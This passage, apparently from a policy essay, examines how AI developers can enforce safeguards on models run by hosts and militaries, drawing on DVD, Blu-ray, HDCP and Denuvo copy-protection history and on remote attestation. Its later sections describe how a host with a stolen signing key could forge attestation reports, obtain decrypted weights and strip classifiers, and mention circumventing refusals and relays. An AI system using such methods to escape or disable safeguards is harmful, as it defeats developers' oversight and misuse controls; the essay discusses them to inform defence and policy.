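OpenAI wrote that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself (edge deployment), which its agreement does not allow. A drone that depends on a model in a distant data centre loses access to it when an enemy jams the radio link, so a military that wants the drone to keep fighting has to put the software on board. Keeping the weights in a data centre prevents onboard use without relying on anyone's promise or on a classifier to identify the user's purpose.

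But a model does not always have to run on a weapon to direct it. Crews already fly armed drones by satellite from other continents. A model in a data centre could study video, choose a target and send coordinates to a weapon that steers itself for the last few minutes. A delay of several seconds would rule out aerial combat but matter little for a strike on a parked truck. Cloud hosting does not prevent a model from studying the video, choosing the target or sending the coordinates, as long as the link works.

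Whether a use is permitted here depends on whether a person makes the decision, and that happens after the model has answered. The same list of targets might go to an officer who studies each one for an hour, to an officer who approves 50 in ten minutes, or straight to the weapon. OpenAI's classifiers would receive the same list in every case. Its cleared engineers might learn how the list was used if they worked alongside the unit, so they are probably more useful than the classifiers for checking whether a person made the decision.

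The military could also use a cloud model to write targeting software that later runs on a drone with no connection to OpenAI. The model would then have helped to build an autonomous weapon without directing one, and the published clauses do not clearly forbid that. OpenAI is right that its model will not fly a drone that is out of radio contact. But its announcement also includes the question of whether the deal will let the Department power autonomous weapons with its models, which OpenAI answers "No", and cloud hosting is not enough to support that answer.

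### What OpenAI could do about a breach

The only remedy OpenAI names for a breach is to end the contract, which is the usual remedy. Its control over the safety stack should give it a milder option to try first. If it found that one office was analysing Americans' location data, it could presumably update a classifier to block that kind of request and leave the rest of the service running. Anthropic did not have this option because it could not change a deployed model.

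A lawsuit by OpenAI would probably achieve little. Under American law, suppliers who sue the federal government over a contract can mostly claim only money, and OpenAI would lose very little money if the government breached the surveillance clause. The evidence would be secret, so OpenAI's staff could not show it to reporters without risking prosecution. They could go to the Department's inspector general or to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence, but government officials would again decide what to do.

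Google decided to leave Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018 after its employees protested. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares Anthropic's dispute with the tensions over Maven. Google suffered no penalty like the one Anthropic faced in 2026, when the Department threatened to compel Anthropic after it refused the Department's terms, then designated it a security risk while requiring it to keep providing the service for up to six months. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had received.

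The September ruling makes OpenAI's position more awkward. Michael had alleged that Anthropic could disable or alter its model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but Anthropic showed that it could not. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over software that can change what the military's model will answer. The Department trusted OpenAI and accepted this arrangement. If OpenAI blocked a request that officials considered lawful, they could cite the risk of a model failing during an operation, which persuaded the appeals court to rule against Anthropic.

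## Copy protection from DVD to streaming video

Film studios, record labels and game publishers have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. They sell digital works that run on other people's machines, and they want to limit what those people can do with them. Their main tool is digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that let a customer play a film or song but not copy it freely. People have broken nearly every widely used lock, some within a day and others after about ten years. AI developers also depend on machines they do not own, so they can learn from how these companies responded.

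### DVDs and DeCSS

The studios were reluctant to release films on DVD until they had copy protection they trusted. Electronics and computer companies helped them develop the Content Scramble System (CSS) in mid-1996, and the first discs followed in 1997. According to the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), CSS encrypted each film so that only a player with the right keys could show it. Manufacturers received keys for an administrative fee, under a licence that required them to keep the keys secret. The system therefore relied on contracts as well as encryption, and one manufacturer's careless product could undermine it.

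DVD encryption held for a little over two years. In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager named Jon Johansen and two people he had met online extracted the keys from one licensed software player. Johansen seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. He published a program called DeCSS, which turned a DVD into an ordinary video file of nearly the same quality. By the end of the year hundreds of websites were offering it. The studios sent letters demanding that the sites remove it, and some refused.

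The studios also had a new law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. Its section 1201 backs technical locks with legal penalties. It forbids people to circumvent a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work or to distribute tools designed mainly for that purpose. An owner can therefore sue before anyone has made an illegal copy. Courts can award up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and someone who breaks the law wilfully and for profit can go to prison.

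In January 2000, eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers and had posted DeCSS on its website with an article about its origins. Corley argued that computer code is speech, which the US Constitution protects. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that code can be speech but held that Congress could still regulate what this code did. In November 2001 it upheld an order barring him from posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that carried it.

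The order did little to stop DeCSS, which had already spread across websites and newsgroups and even onto T-shirts. The studios couldn't replace CSS either, because the players in millions of homes couldn't have played discs that used a new system. They kept selling DVDs with CSS, and sales grew for years. Downloading a film was slow in 2001, and most customers didn't want to try. CSS also still gave the studios power over manufacturers, because a company that sold an unlicensed player risked a lawsuit under section 1201.

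### The darknet argument

Soon afterwards, in 2002, four Microsoft researchers explained why they expected such locks to keep failing. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital works without permission, including file-sharing networks and discs copied for friends. They reasoned from three premises:

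1. Some users will always have a copyable version of anything widely distributed. An expert will break the lock, or someone will get hold of the work before the lock goes on.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people to each other.

If all three hold, one unlocked copy can supply everyone who wants the work, including the great majority who could not have broken the lock themselves. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post about the paper, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and pointed out that a lock would then have to be perfect to work.

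Methods for breaking copy protection can spread in the same way as the films themselves. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if someone who broke one player could use what they learned to break all the others, and CSS was their main example. In a strong system, someone would have to break each player separately. But even a strong system wouldn't protect a film, because the file from a single broken player would play anywhere.

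The conclusion depends heavily on how well people can share. Biddle and colleagues accepted that even weak copy protection would be highly effective if people copied only within small, isolated groups. Copyright owners can also attack the storage, search tools and players that sharing networks need. Courts had the most success against the central parts of a network. They ordered Napster, the first big file-sharing service, to police its searchable index, and its users left as the choice of songs shrank. Later networks had no central index to attack, and the relay market for Claude is similarly scattered.

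At the end of the paper, the researchers advised sellers that a stronger lock may drive paying customers away, because a locked song is less useful to the buyer than the same song from the darknet. They thought a company would probably make more money by selling unlocked songs and competing on price and convenience.

### Keys that can be revoked

The studios tried to give HD DVD and Blu-ray, the high-definition discs that went on sale in 2006, copy protection that could be repaired after a breach. In the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), each licensed player has its own set of keys. The player combines these with a block of data on the disc to work out the key that decrypts the film. If someone publishes one player's keys, the licensing body can put a new block on future discs that stops that player from decrypting them but still works for all the others.

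The first break came in December 2006, less than a year after the discs went on sale. Someone using a pseudonym released a program that could copy HD DVDs once it had the right keys, and people soon found those keys in software players on ordinary computers. By February 2007, a key that opened every disc then on sale was online. In April the licensing body revoked the affected players' keys, so people using those players had to install an update to watch new films. The licensing body also demanded that websites delete the published key. Users of Digg, a news-sharing site, responded by posting the key so many times that Digg gave up deleting it. A key to the revised discs was public by the end of May.

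Revoking compromised AACS keys worked as designed, but it protected new discs for only weeks before attackers found new keys. It couldn't protect discs already sold, because they would always carry the old media key block. Anthropic has a similar difficulty with relays, whose suppliers replace banned accounts at least as quickly as attackers found new AACS keys.

Revocation fails if the attacker can make new keys. Intel's High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects video on its way from a player to a screen. It encrypts the signal on the cable and lets each device check that the other has a licence, according to Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. In September 2010, roughly ten years after Intel introduced HDCP, someone anonymously published the master key used to generate every device's keys. Intel confirmed to reporters that the master key could produce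 new, working device keys, according to CBS News' *Intel*. After that, revoking a device achieved little, because anyone with the master key could create another device that looked licensed.

The cracking of the HDCP master key had much less effect than the break of CSS. The security writer Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted an argument that exploiting the key would take custom hardware, whereas anybody could download DeCSS. One of his readers doubted this, and a German university team built a working device the next year for about €200. But the team thought it would be of little use to pirates, who could already copy films more easily from the disc.

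Intel's response was mostly legal and commercial. According to TechSpot's *Intel*, the company said that several hundred licensees would go on using the system and that it could use the DMCA against anyone who sold a device based on the leak. Television makers are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so the licence and the law kept them compliant after the leak. The studios later required a redesigned version of HDCP for 4K films, and some early 4K televisions couldn't show them.

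### Why the record labels gave up and streaming did not

The record labels began from a worse position, because compact discs had never had copy protection. In 2005 Sony BMG tried to add it with software that installed itself on customers' computers and hid there. The software also made the computers easier to attack, and the company had to recall the discs and settle lawsuits.

Online shops sold copy-protected songs, but the same songs were available without protection on compact discs. In an open letter in February 2007, Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, estimated that online shops had sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while the labels had sold over 20 billion unprotected ones on discs. EMI agreed to drop copy protection in April 2007, and by early 2009 all the big labels had agreed to do the same in Apple's shop, then the largest.

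Copy protection on one distribution channel does little when the same product is available unprotected through another. Similarly, when several companies host a model, someone who wants to misuse it only needs to find the least careful host.

Streaming services brought back copy protection, with several levels of strength. Google's Widevine, which many of them use, has three levels. At the highest, a protected part of the device's processor handles the keys and the decrypted video, and at the lowest, ordinary software does. A service such as Netflix can then send its highest-quality video only to devices with the stronger protection. In January 2019 David Buchanan, a security researcher, announced that he had broken the software level after a few evenings' work. The services lost less than the studios had when CSS was broken, because devices at that level usually received only lower-quality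 video.

Attackers have extracted keys from devices with hardware protection too. A service can respond by refusing such a device or sending it lower-quality video. Each device also has its own keys, which limits the damage. Biddle and colleagues observed that a pay-television company's possible losses grow with the number of customers who share a key. But good copies of popular series still tend to appear online within hours of release, which is consistent with the darknet argument.

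Streaming succeeded mainly because it was cheap and convenient, much as the four researchers had advised. It also runs on the owners' own computers, so they can change the rules without touching anything in the customer's home. When Netflix began charging American households for sharing a password in 2023, it enforced the rule through its accounts, whereas a seller of discs could not have found out who was lending them. Netflix gained 5.9 million subscribers worldwide that quarter.

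### What a delay is worth

Game publishers have a good reply to the darknet argument: copy protection can pay for itself even if someone eventually breaks it. Many use Denuvo, which makes games hard to copy. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, between September 2014 and December 2022. He estimated how much a publisher lost when someone released a cracked copy.

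| When the crack appeared | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | About 20% |
| After six weeks | About 5% |
| After twelve weeks | Almost none |

These figures come from WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). They are consistent with a crack removing about a fifth of the revenue still to come. If so, a 5% total loss from a crack after six weeks would mean that the game had about a quarter of its revenue left to earn. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* gives a similar average loss of about 19% in each week after a crack. heise's *Games* gives a lower average of 15% over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%.

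Volckmann had no sales figures for most of the games, so he estimated relative sales from new user reviews and the number of people playing. The comparison would also be misleading if crackers chose games that were going to sell badly anyway. He looked for signs of this and found that a game's characteristics, such as its price and ratings, did not explain how likely it was to be cracked.

He saw little reason to keep Denuvo for longer than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*, because players dislike its technical side effects and by then there is almost nothing left to protect. But a publisher can't count on getting those three months. In *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, Schneier called Denuvo probably the best system of its kind and noted that people were regularly cracking it within a day.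 Denuvo's makers responded to such periods by releasing new versions, which resisted cracking for a while.

### Whether section 1201 covers AI safeguards

If AI safeguards counted as locks under section 1201, developers could sue people who got past them, including people who had never agreed to a contract. Researchers who test safeguards would face the same threat, and past cases give them reason to worry. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated a protection system for digital music, was threatened with legal action if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges.

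Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt some uses from the ban on circumvention. In the round that ended in October 2024, several groups asked for an exemption for research into biased, harmful or otherwise untrustworthy AI output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing it, mainly because the law probably didn't forbid the research.

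The Office examined three kinds of barrier. It had no doubt that a login is an access control under section 1201, since users need a password or key to get in. But most trial courts that have considered the question have held that entering a valid password without permission does not circumvent the control. A banned researcher who opens a new account therefore breaks the company's terms but probably does not violate section 1201.

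Limits on how many requests a user may send did not qualify either. Under the statute, a lock must require the user to apply some information, process or treatment to reach the work, and a request limit only requires the user to wait.

The third kind, which the Office called algorithmic safeguards, covers most of what AI developers rely on, including filters that screen prompts and answers, hidden instructions, and the training that makes a model refuse. The Office found that these safeguards don't control access to a copyrighted work, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through in ordinary use without a key. A prompt written to get around a refusal goes through the same process as any other prompt, so it doesn't switch off or bypass the safeguard in the technical sense.

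The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, agreed with most of this but wanted to grant the exemption. It thought that getting a model to reveal hidden instructions it had been trained to withhold could count as circumvention. It also gave weight to researchers who said that fear of the law discouraged their work. The Office replied that nobody had identified a project that section 1201 had stopped. It thought the real obstacle was that companies could close researchers' accounts, which an exemption would not prevent. It also worried that granting one might suggest that similar work without an exemption was illegal.

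In the final rule published in the Federal Register (2024), the Librarian accepted the recommendation and called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies". IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official stressed that the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself. Exemptions last three years, so researchers can try again in the next round.

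This reasoning is better for researchers than for developers. The studios could sue anyone who distributed DeCSS, but a developer would have trouble using section 1201 against someone who published a way around a classifier. Section 1201 would also not help much against relays, because a relay that uses a stolen key is entering a valid key. Microsoft included a circumvention claim in its case against Storm-2139, and the Office's view suggests that stolen keys alone would not support it. But the Office was judging a particular request on what it called a thin record, and courts are free to disagree. The Ninth Circuit held the maker of Glider liable for defeating Blizzard's technical locks, even though the players had not infringed Blizzard's copyright.

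Encrypting a model's weights would fit section 1201 much better, since nobody can read encrypted weights without a key. But the section protects only copyrighted works, and the U.S. Copyright Office noted that nobody had conclusively settled whether a generative AI model is one.

### How far the comparison holds

People must be able to see and hear a film, so every viewer's device must unlock it at some point. A hosted model never has to leave the data centre. Its users receive answers, so someone who gets past a classifier obtains an answer to one request, not a copy of the model. The main premise of the darknet argument does not hold for the weights, because only a few companies have them. The darknet paper excluded military and industrial secrets from its argument for this reason.

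| | Film on disc | Streamed film | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a complete copy | Every buyer | Every viewer's device, while it plays | The developer and its hosts | Anyone who downloads it |
| What one successful break releases | The whole film | The whole film | Answers to forbidden requests | Nothing further, as the weights are already public |
| How the owner can respond | New keys for future discs | Refuse the device or send it a worse picture | Update the safeguard for every user | Publish a safer version and hope people adopt it |

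A method of bypassing a hosted model's safeguards can still spread as DeCSS did, and it may work on every cloud that runs the same classifiers. Unlike the studios with DVDs, however, a developer can repair the safeguards, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and no old copy stays vulnerable once the hosts have installed the fix.

A model's answers leave the data centre, and a rival can train its own model on them, a process called distillation. The rival's model is an imperfect copy, a bit like a film recorded from a cinema seat, but the developer cannot control it.

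The weights are the larger worry once other companies host them. If leaks are independent and each of N holders has a chance p of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a million people own a film and each has a one in 100,000 chance of releasing it. Someone will almost certainly release it. If four companies hold a model's weights and each has a 1% chance per year of losing them, the risk is about 4% a year, or 18% over five years. Two more hosts would raise the yearly risk to nearly 6%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a developer can reasonably trust a handful of hosts and not thousands of customers.

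Such leaks have already happened. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies stayed in circulation. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A cloud company's position is closer to that of Mistral's customer than to that of Meta's researchers. Biddle and colleagues expected businesses to be safer customers than the public because businesses mostly try to obey the law, but a law-abiding company can still have a careless or disloyal employee.

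Mistral's chief executive also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A developer could give each host a slightly different version of the weights, so that a leaked copy would identify its source. The darknet paper called this fingerprinting and described it as more practical than most alternatives, although someone with several versions might be able to combine them to obscure the mark. Fingerprinting would probably deter a cloud company, which the developer could find and sue, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. To keep the weights from the host's own staff, a developer would need hardware that isolates the weights from the machine's operator.

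Anyone could play a copied song on a home computer, but the largest AI models are expensive to run, which should slow the spread of a stolen model among hobbyists and petty criminals. The expense would not stop a government or a company with its own data centre.

Delay has some value for AI developers too. If a developer keeps its weights secret until downloadable models can do the same things, a later theft adds little to what criminals already have. But delay helps a game publisher more, because most buyers have paid within twelve weeks and the publisher then has almost nothing left to lose. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in its first week could still do so years later, and a single successful attack might do more damage than all the copying the studios ever suffered.

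## Remote attestation on hardware the developer does not own

A host can store a model's weights encrypted, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. The weights can be decrypted there without the host's staff being able to read them. The processor can also produce a remote attestation, a signed report that lets a distant party check which software the protected part has loaded. With both, a developer could refuse to let its model run on a host's machine until the host had loaded the developer's safeguards.

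Hardware that supports remote attestation is already on sale, but companies use it mainly to keep data and weights secret. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server, which a host always has, could forge the signed attestation reports.

### Making safeguards a condition of the key

A detailed public design for running a model this way is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. The design is meant to protect weights and customers' data, but a developer could adapt it to enforce a classifier:

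1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host. It keeps the decryption key on a server of its own.
2. The host loads a program into the protected part of the processor. The program contains the software that runs the model and the classifier that every prompt and answer must pass through.
3. As the program loads, the processor calculates a measurement, a long number that depends on the program's exact contents.
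4. The developer sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and an encryption key that the program has just created.
5. The developer checks the signature, the random number and the measurement, which must equal a value it has approved.
6. If all three are correct, the developer sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only that program can read it.

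The random number stops the host from reusing an old report. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that putting the program's own encryption key in the report also ties the report to the connection in use, so a host cannot show the developer one machine and send the key to another.

### What happens when the host removes the classifier

Suppose the program has three numbered components: a loader (417), a classifier (706) and a recorder that stores each exchange (238). A hypothetical processor measures them by starting from zero and, for each component, multiplying the running total by 31, adding the component's number and keeping the last three digits.

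- Loader: 0 × 31 + 417 = 417
- Classifier: 417 × 31 + 706 = 13,633, which leaves 633
- Recorder: 633 × 31 + 238 = 19,861, which leaves 861

The developer approves 861. If the host later removes the classifier to save money, the recorder follows the loader directly, and the calculation becomes 417 × 31 + 238 = 13,165, whose last three digits are 165. The developer's server receives 165 instead of 861 and withholds the key, so the host has an encrypted file that it cannot run.

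The host could change 165 to 861 in the report, but the signature would no longer match. It could send a genuine report from last week, but that would contain the wrong random number. It could also look for a different program whose measurement is also 861, which would be easy here because there are only a thousand possible values. Real systems use functions such as SHA-384, which has 2^384 possible values, a 116-digit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second program with the same value.

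In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a research prototype they built on the same principle. It proves to the users of an AI agent that the agent's answers went through a particular safety filter. The researchers changed a line of the filter's code in ten trials, and the measurement didn't match in any of them. They also altered the signed report in 100 trials and the answer in another 100, and the check caught every change.

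The protection slowed the filters and the answers by 25% to 38%, and each signed report took another tenth of a second. It also needed a larger server, which cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, but that is still very little next to the cost of running a large model.

### What the measurement has to cover

One of the prototype's filters was a classifier, Llama Guard, which ran on an outside service. The measured program sent text to that service and acted on the reply. The attestation report therefore proved that the program had requested a classification, but users still had to trust the service to run the right classifier. A developer would need to put the classifier inside the protected program or require a separate attestation for it.

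A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. If the host could raise the threshold after launch, it could let every request through without changing the measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that a machine was launched with approved software. The developer therefore also has to make sure that nothing important can change after launch.

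The companies also have to agree on who builds the program. A host may worry that the developer's program would leak customers' prompts, while the developer may worry that the host's would leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the host and developer both audit the source code, then build the program independently and check that the results are identical. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is benign, so without an audit, a matching measurement is little evidence of safety.

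Where the developer keeps the key is just as important. The easiest place is the host's key-management service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A developer that doesn't trust the host would have to run the key server elsewhere. The host would then depend on the developer whenever it started a new machine, so an outage at the developer could also disrupt service for the host's customers.

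This arrangement would make updates and recalls much easier to enforce. When Anthropic built its new classifier for Claude Fable 5, it could have approved the new program's measurement and stopped accepting the old one. Hosts without the update could not have started the model. Machines already running it would still have the key in memory, so the program would need to shut down regularly and request the key again. If each run were limited to one hour, Anthropic could have ended Amazon's use of the model, including any internal use, within an hour in June without Amazon's cooperation.

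Some customers would object to a developer being able to shut down a model through a key server. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic in September worried about models shutting down during military operations. Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov, but a key server would have allowed it to.

### Whom existing systems protect

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple runs the servers, and the system protects users from Apple and its staff. The phone encrypts each request and uses attestation to ensure that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Apple lets outside researchers inspect that software. A developer checking a host would instead use attestation to decide whether the host may run the developer's model.

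In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the developer, the host and the customer all distrust one another. It can hide the weights from the host and the customer, and prompts and answers from the host and the developer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) described the company as "researching and building" this technology, so the paper set out a plan rather than how Anthropic already served Claude.

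Google also supplies its Gemini models on machines in customers' own buildings, mainly for governments and regulated companies that cannot send data to an outside cloud. The customer controls this hardware. The protection is meant to keep the customer from copying Gemini's weights and to keep the customer's data private. Some of these installations have no internet connection, so Google cannot watch for misuse as it does on its own cloud.

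Google's on-premises service uses Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends the protected area from the main processor to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's computation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the technology protects prompts, answers and weights from the host's operating system and from the software that divides a server between customers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that Nvidia's earlier H100 chips left the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt these links, which makes the technology much more practical for large models, because they have to be spread over several GPUs.

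| System | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests | Apple, as developer and host |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Weights, prompts and answers | The host, and the other parties |
| Gemini on customers' premises | Gemini's weights and the customer's data | The customer, for the weights; outsiders, for the data |
| Nvidia's confidential computing | Weights, prompts and answers | The host's system software |
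| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and answers | The infrastructure operator |
| Jin and colleagues' prototype | Users who rely on a stated safety filter | The agent's developer |

Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial product from another AI developer. No company seems to have announced a product that uses attestation to make a host run misuse safeguards. Jin and colleagues' prototype comes closest, but it lets users check the company that built an agent rather than letting a developer check its host.

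More companies may adopt confidential computing for privacy. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services that use it by mid-2027. These services could make misuse harder to detect because the host couldn't read prompts to review them. A developer would have to run its monitoring inside the protected area and decide what information could leave it.

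OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is supposed to tell OpenAI only the type and severity of suspicious activity. Attestation could help customers verify this. A customer could inspect the monitoring program to confirm that it sends nothing else, then use attestation to check that OpenAI was running that program. An update would change the measurement that attestation reports, so OpenAI could not quietly replace the program with one that sent it more data.

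### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that defeat these protections on servers the attacker can physically reach. TEE.fail extends WireTap, an earlier attack by the same group, to newer servers.

| Attack | Reported cost of equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | The signing key of an older Intel server, which allowed forged reports |
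| Battering RAM | About $50 | The secrecy of protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Signing keys on fully updated Intel servers, secrets on AMD servers, and checks on Nvidia GPUs |

The price of Battering RAM comes from The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts. They took a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software running without any protection.

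They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. In one demonstration, a service for running language models passed the Nvidia check while its work ran with no protection.

In the example with three components, a host with such a key could sign a report giving the measurement as 861 when the correct value for its program was 165. The developer's server would then send the host the decryption key for the weights. The host could decrypt them outside the protected area, remove every safeguard and keep a copy. A developer that relied on attestation alone could lose the secrecy of its weights as well as the protection of its classifier. The attack would need only one compromised processor whose reports the developer accepted, much as one software player with a poorly protected key was enough to undermine the encryption on DVDs.

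Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the problem on existing processors with a software update.

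That position is reasonable for a bank that trusts Amazon's data centres and worries about hackers. It is much less helpful to a developer that wants to check Amazon, because the chip makers assume that the data centre's owner, in this case Amazon, will keep attackers away from the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed physical access among the risks several months before TEE.fail. They also cited the research organisation RAND, which recommends securing the most dangerous models with protected hardware that resists physical attack.

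The attacks would still be hard to carry out in a large cloud company's data centre. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that an attacker would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric checks, and that several people would probably know about it. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

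Attestation could therefore still catch many ordinary failures at Amazon or Google. An engineer might remove a classifier by mistake, a manager might switch it off to make answers faster, or a hacker might take over a server remotely. None of them is likely to open up the machine. Attestation is less reliable at a small, little-known host that rents out cheap access, because the owner may be able to open up the server with nobody watching.

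### Findings and fixes in 2026

Some attacks need only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's protection that a malicious host could exploit without physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a host could read and change protected data and forge attestation reports. The researchers had reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD released fixes for three generations of its server processors when the findings became public.

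A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software could also extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

Software flaws are easier to fix than the physical attacks, but the developer must check whether the host has installed the fix. Attestation reports normally include the processor's security version, so the developer can reject out-of-date machines. This check would not help if someone had already stolen the secret that makes a report trustworthy.

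Most of the work on the physical attacks in 2026 has gone into proving where a machine is. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considered it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes and proposed that a company such as Google sign a certificate for each processor it manages. A developer would accept reports only from processors with such a certificate. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar system for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies that register with it.

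Such a certificate would stop someone from passing off a home server as one of Google's. But it relies on Google to protect its machines, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach them. The certificate therefore helps a developer confirm that it is dealing with Google, but not check what Google does.

Some systems give the host even more control over the evidence. The Ritual engineer pointed out that only Amazon can sign reports for Nitro, the system Amazon uses to isolate software on its cloud. A developer that used Nitro to check Amazon would rely on Amazon's own signature. Jin and colleagues ran their prototype on Nitro and explicitly assumed that Amazon was trustworthy, which made sense because they wanted to check someone else. Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, so on those machines the company that runs the model may also vouch for the hardware.

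Researchers have studied ways to avoid trusting the hardware at all. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights, but generating one for a large model is still far too slow and expensive for ordinary use.

### What attestation cannot prove

Even if nobody could forge a report, attestation would show only which software a machine had loaded. That would reveal some things that audits based on comparing answers cannot, such as whether a recorder is installed. It would not verify safeguards that depend on people or on events outside the machine.

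| Safeguard | What attestation could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The host loaded the developer's weights | Whether the training resists a new kind of misuse |
| Classifiers | Every request passes through the approved classifier | Whether the classifier is accurate |
| Monitoring | The program creates records and sends alerts | Whether the host keeps the records and anyone reads the alerts |
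| Account controls | The program checks for a valid login | Who is using the login |
| Contract terms | The program enforces any terms written into its code | Whether the customer keeps the other promises |

Attestation would do little against relays, because even if the host runs exactly the program Anthropic approved, that program may have no information about who typed the prompt.

Remote attestation also can't show how an answer will be used. It would confirm to OpenAI that its classifier was running, but the classifier still could not determine whether a military analyst's location records came from foreign fighters or American protesters.

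Monitoring is a harder case because software can prove only part of it. The protected program could withhold its answer until another computer confirmed receiving an alert. That would show that the alert arrived, but Amazon's reviewers might still leave it unread for months. The developer could require the program to send alerts directly to its own staff, but customers objected to that kind of sharing on Bedrock. The program can also encrypt its records so that the host cannot alter them unnoticed, but the host can still delete any that are stored on its disks.

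Even a perfect attestation can prove only that an approved safeguard is running, not how well it works. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and only 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. Jin and colleagues also warned that someone could study a public filter to find ways around it, and they cautioned against advertising their system as proof of safety.

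### Ansari's review of twenty mechanisms

Attestation is one of many ways to control a model after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares twenty, including usage records, identity checks, output filters and rate limits. Ansari chose them from 27 candidates, keeping those that were distinct from the others and had support in academic research and AI companies' documentation.

The evidence on products came from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026. Ansari rated fifteen mechanisms "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already used the underlying technology commercially. The technology may still be too weak to enforce a rule. For example, reports on what a model can do count as deployable, although outsiders have to trust the company that writes them.

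Two more mechanisms, including running a model with attestation, were two or three years away. Two others needed longer research, and one was speculative. None of the four companies offered attestation through the services where customers send prompts, although the necessary hardware was already available. Ansari concluded that product decisions were holding it back more than missing technology.

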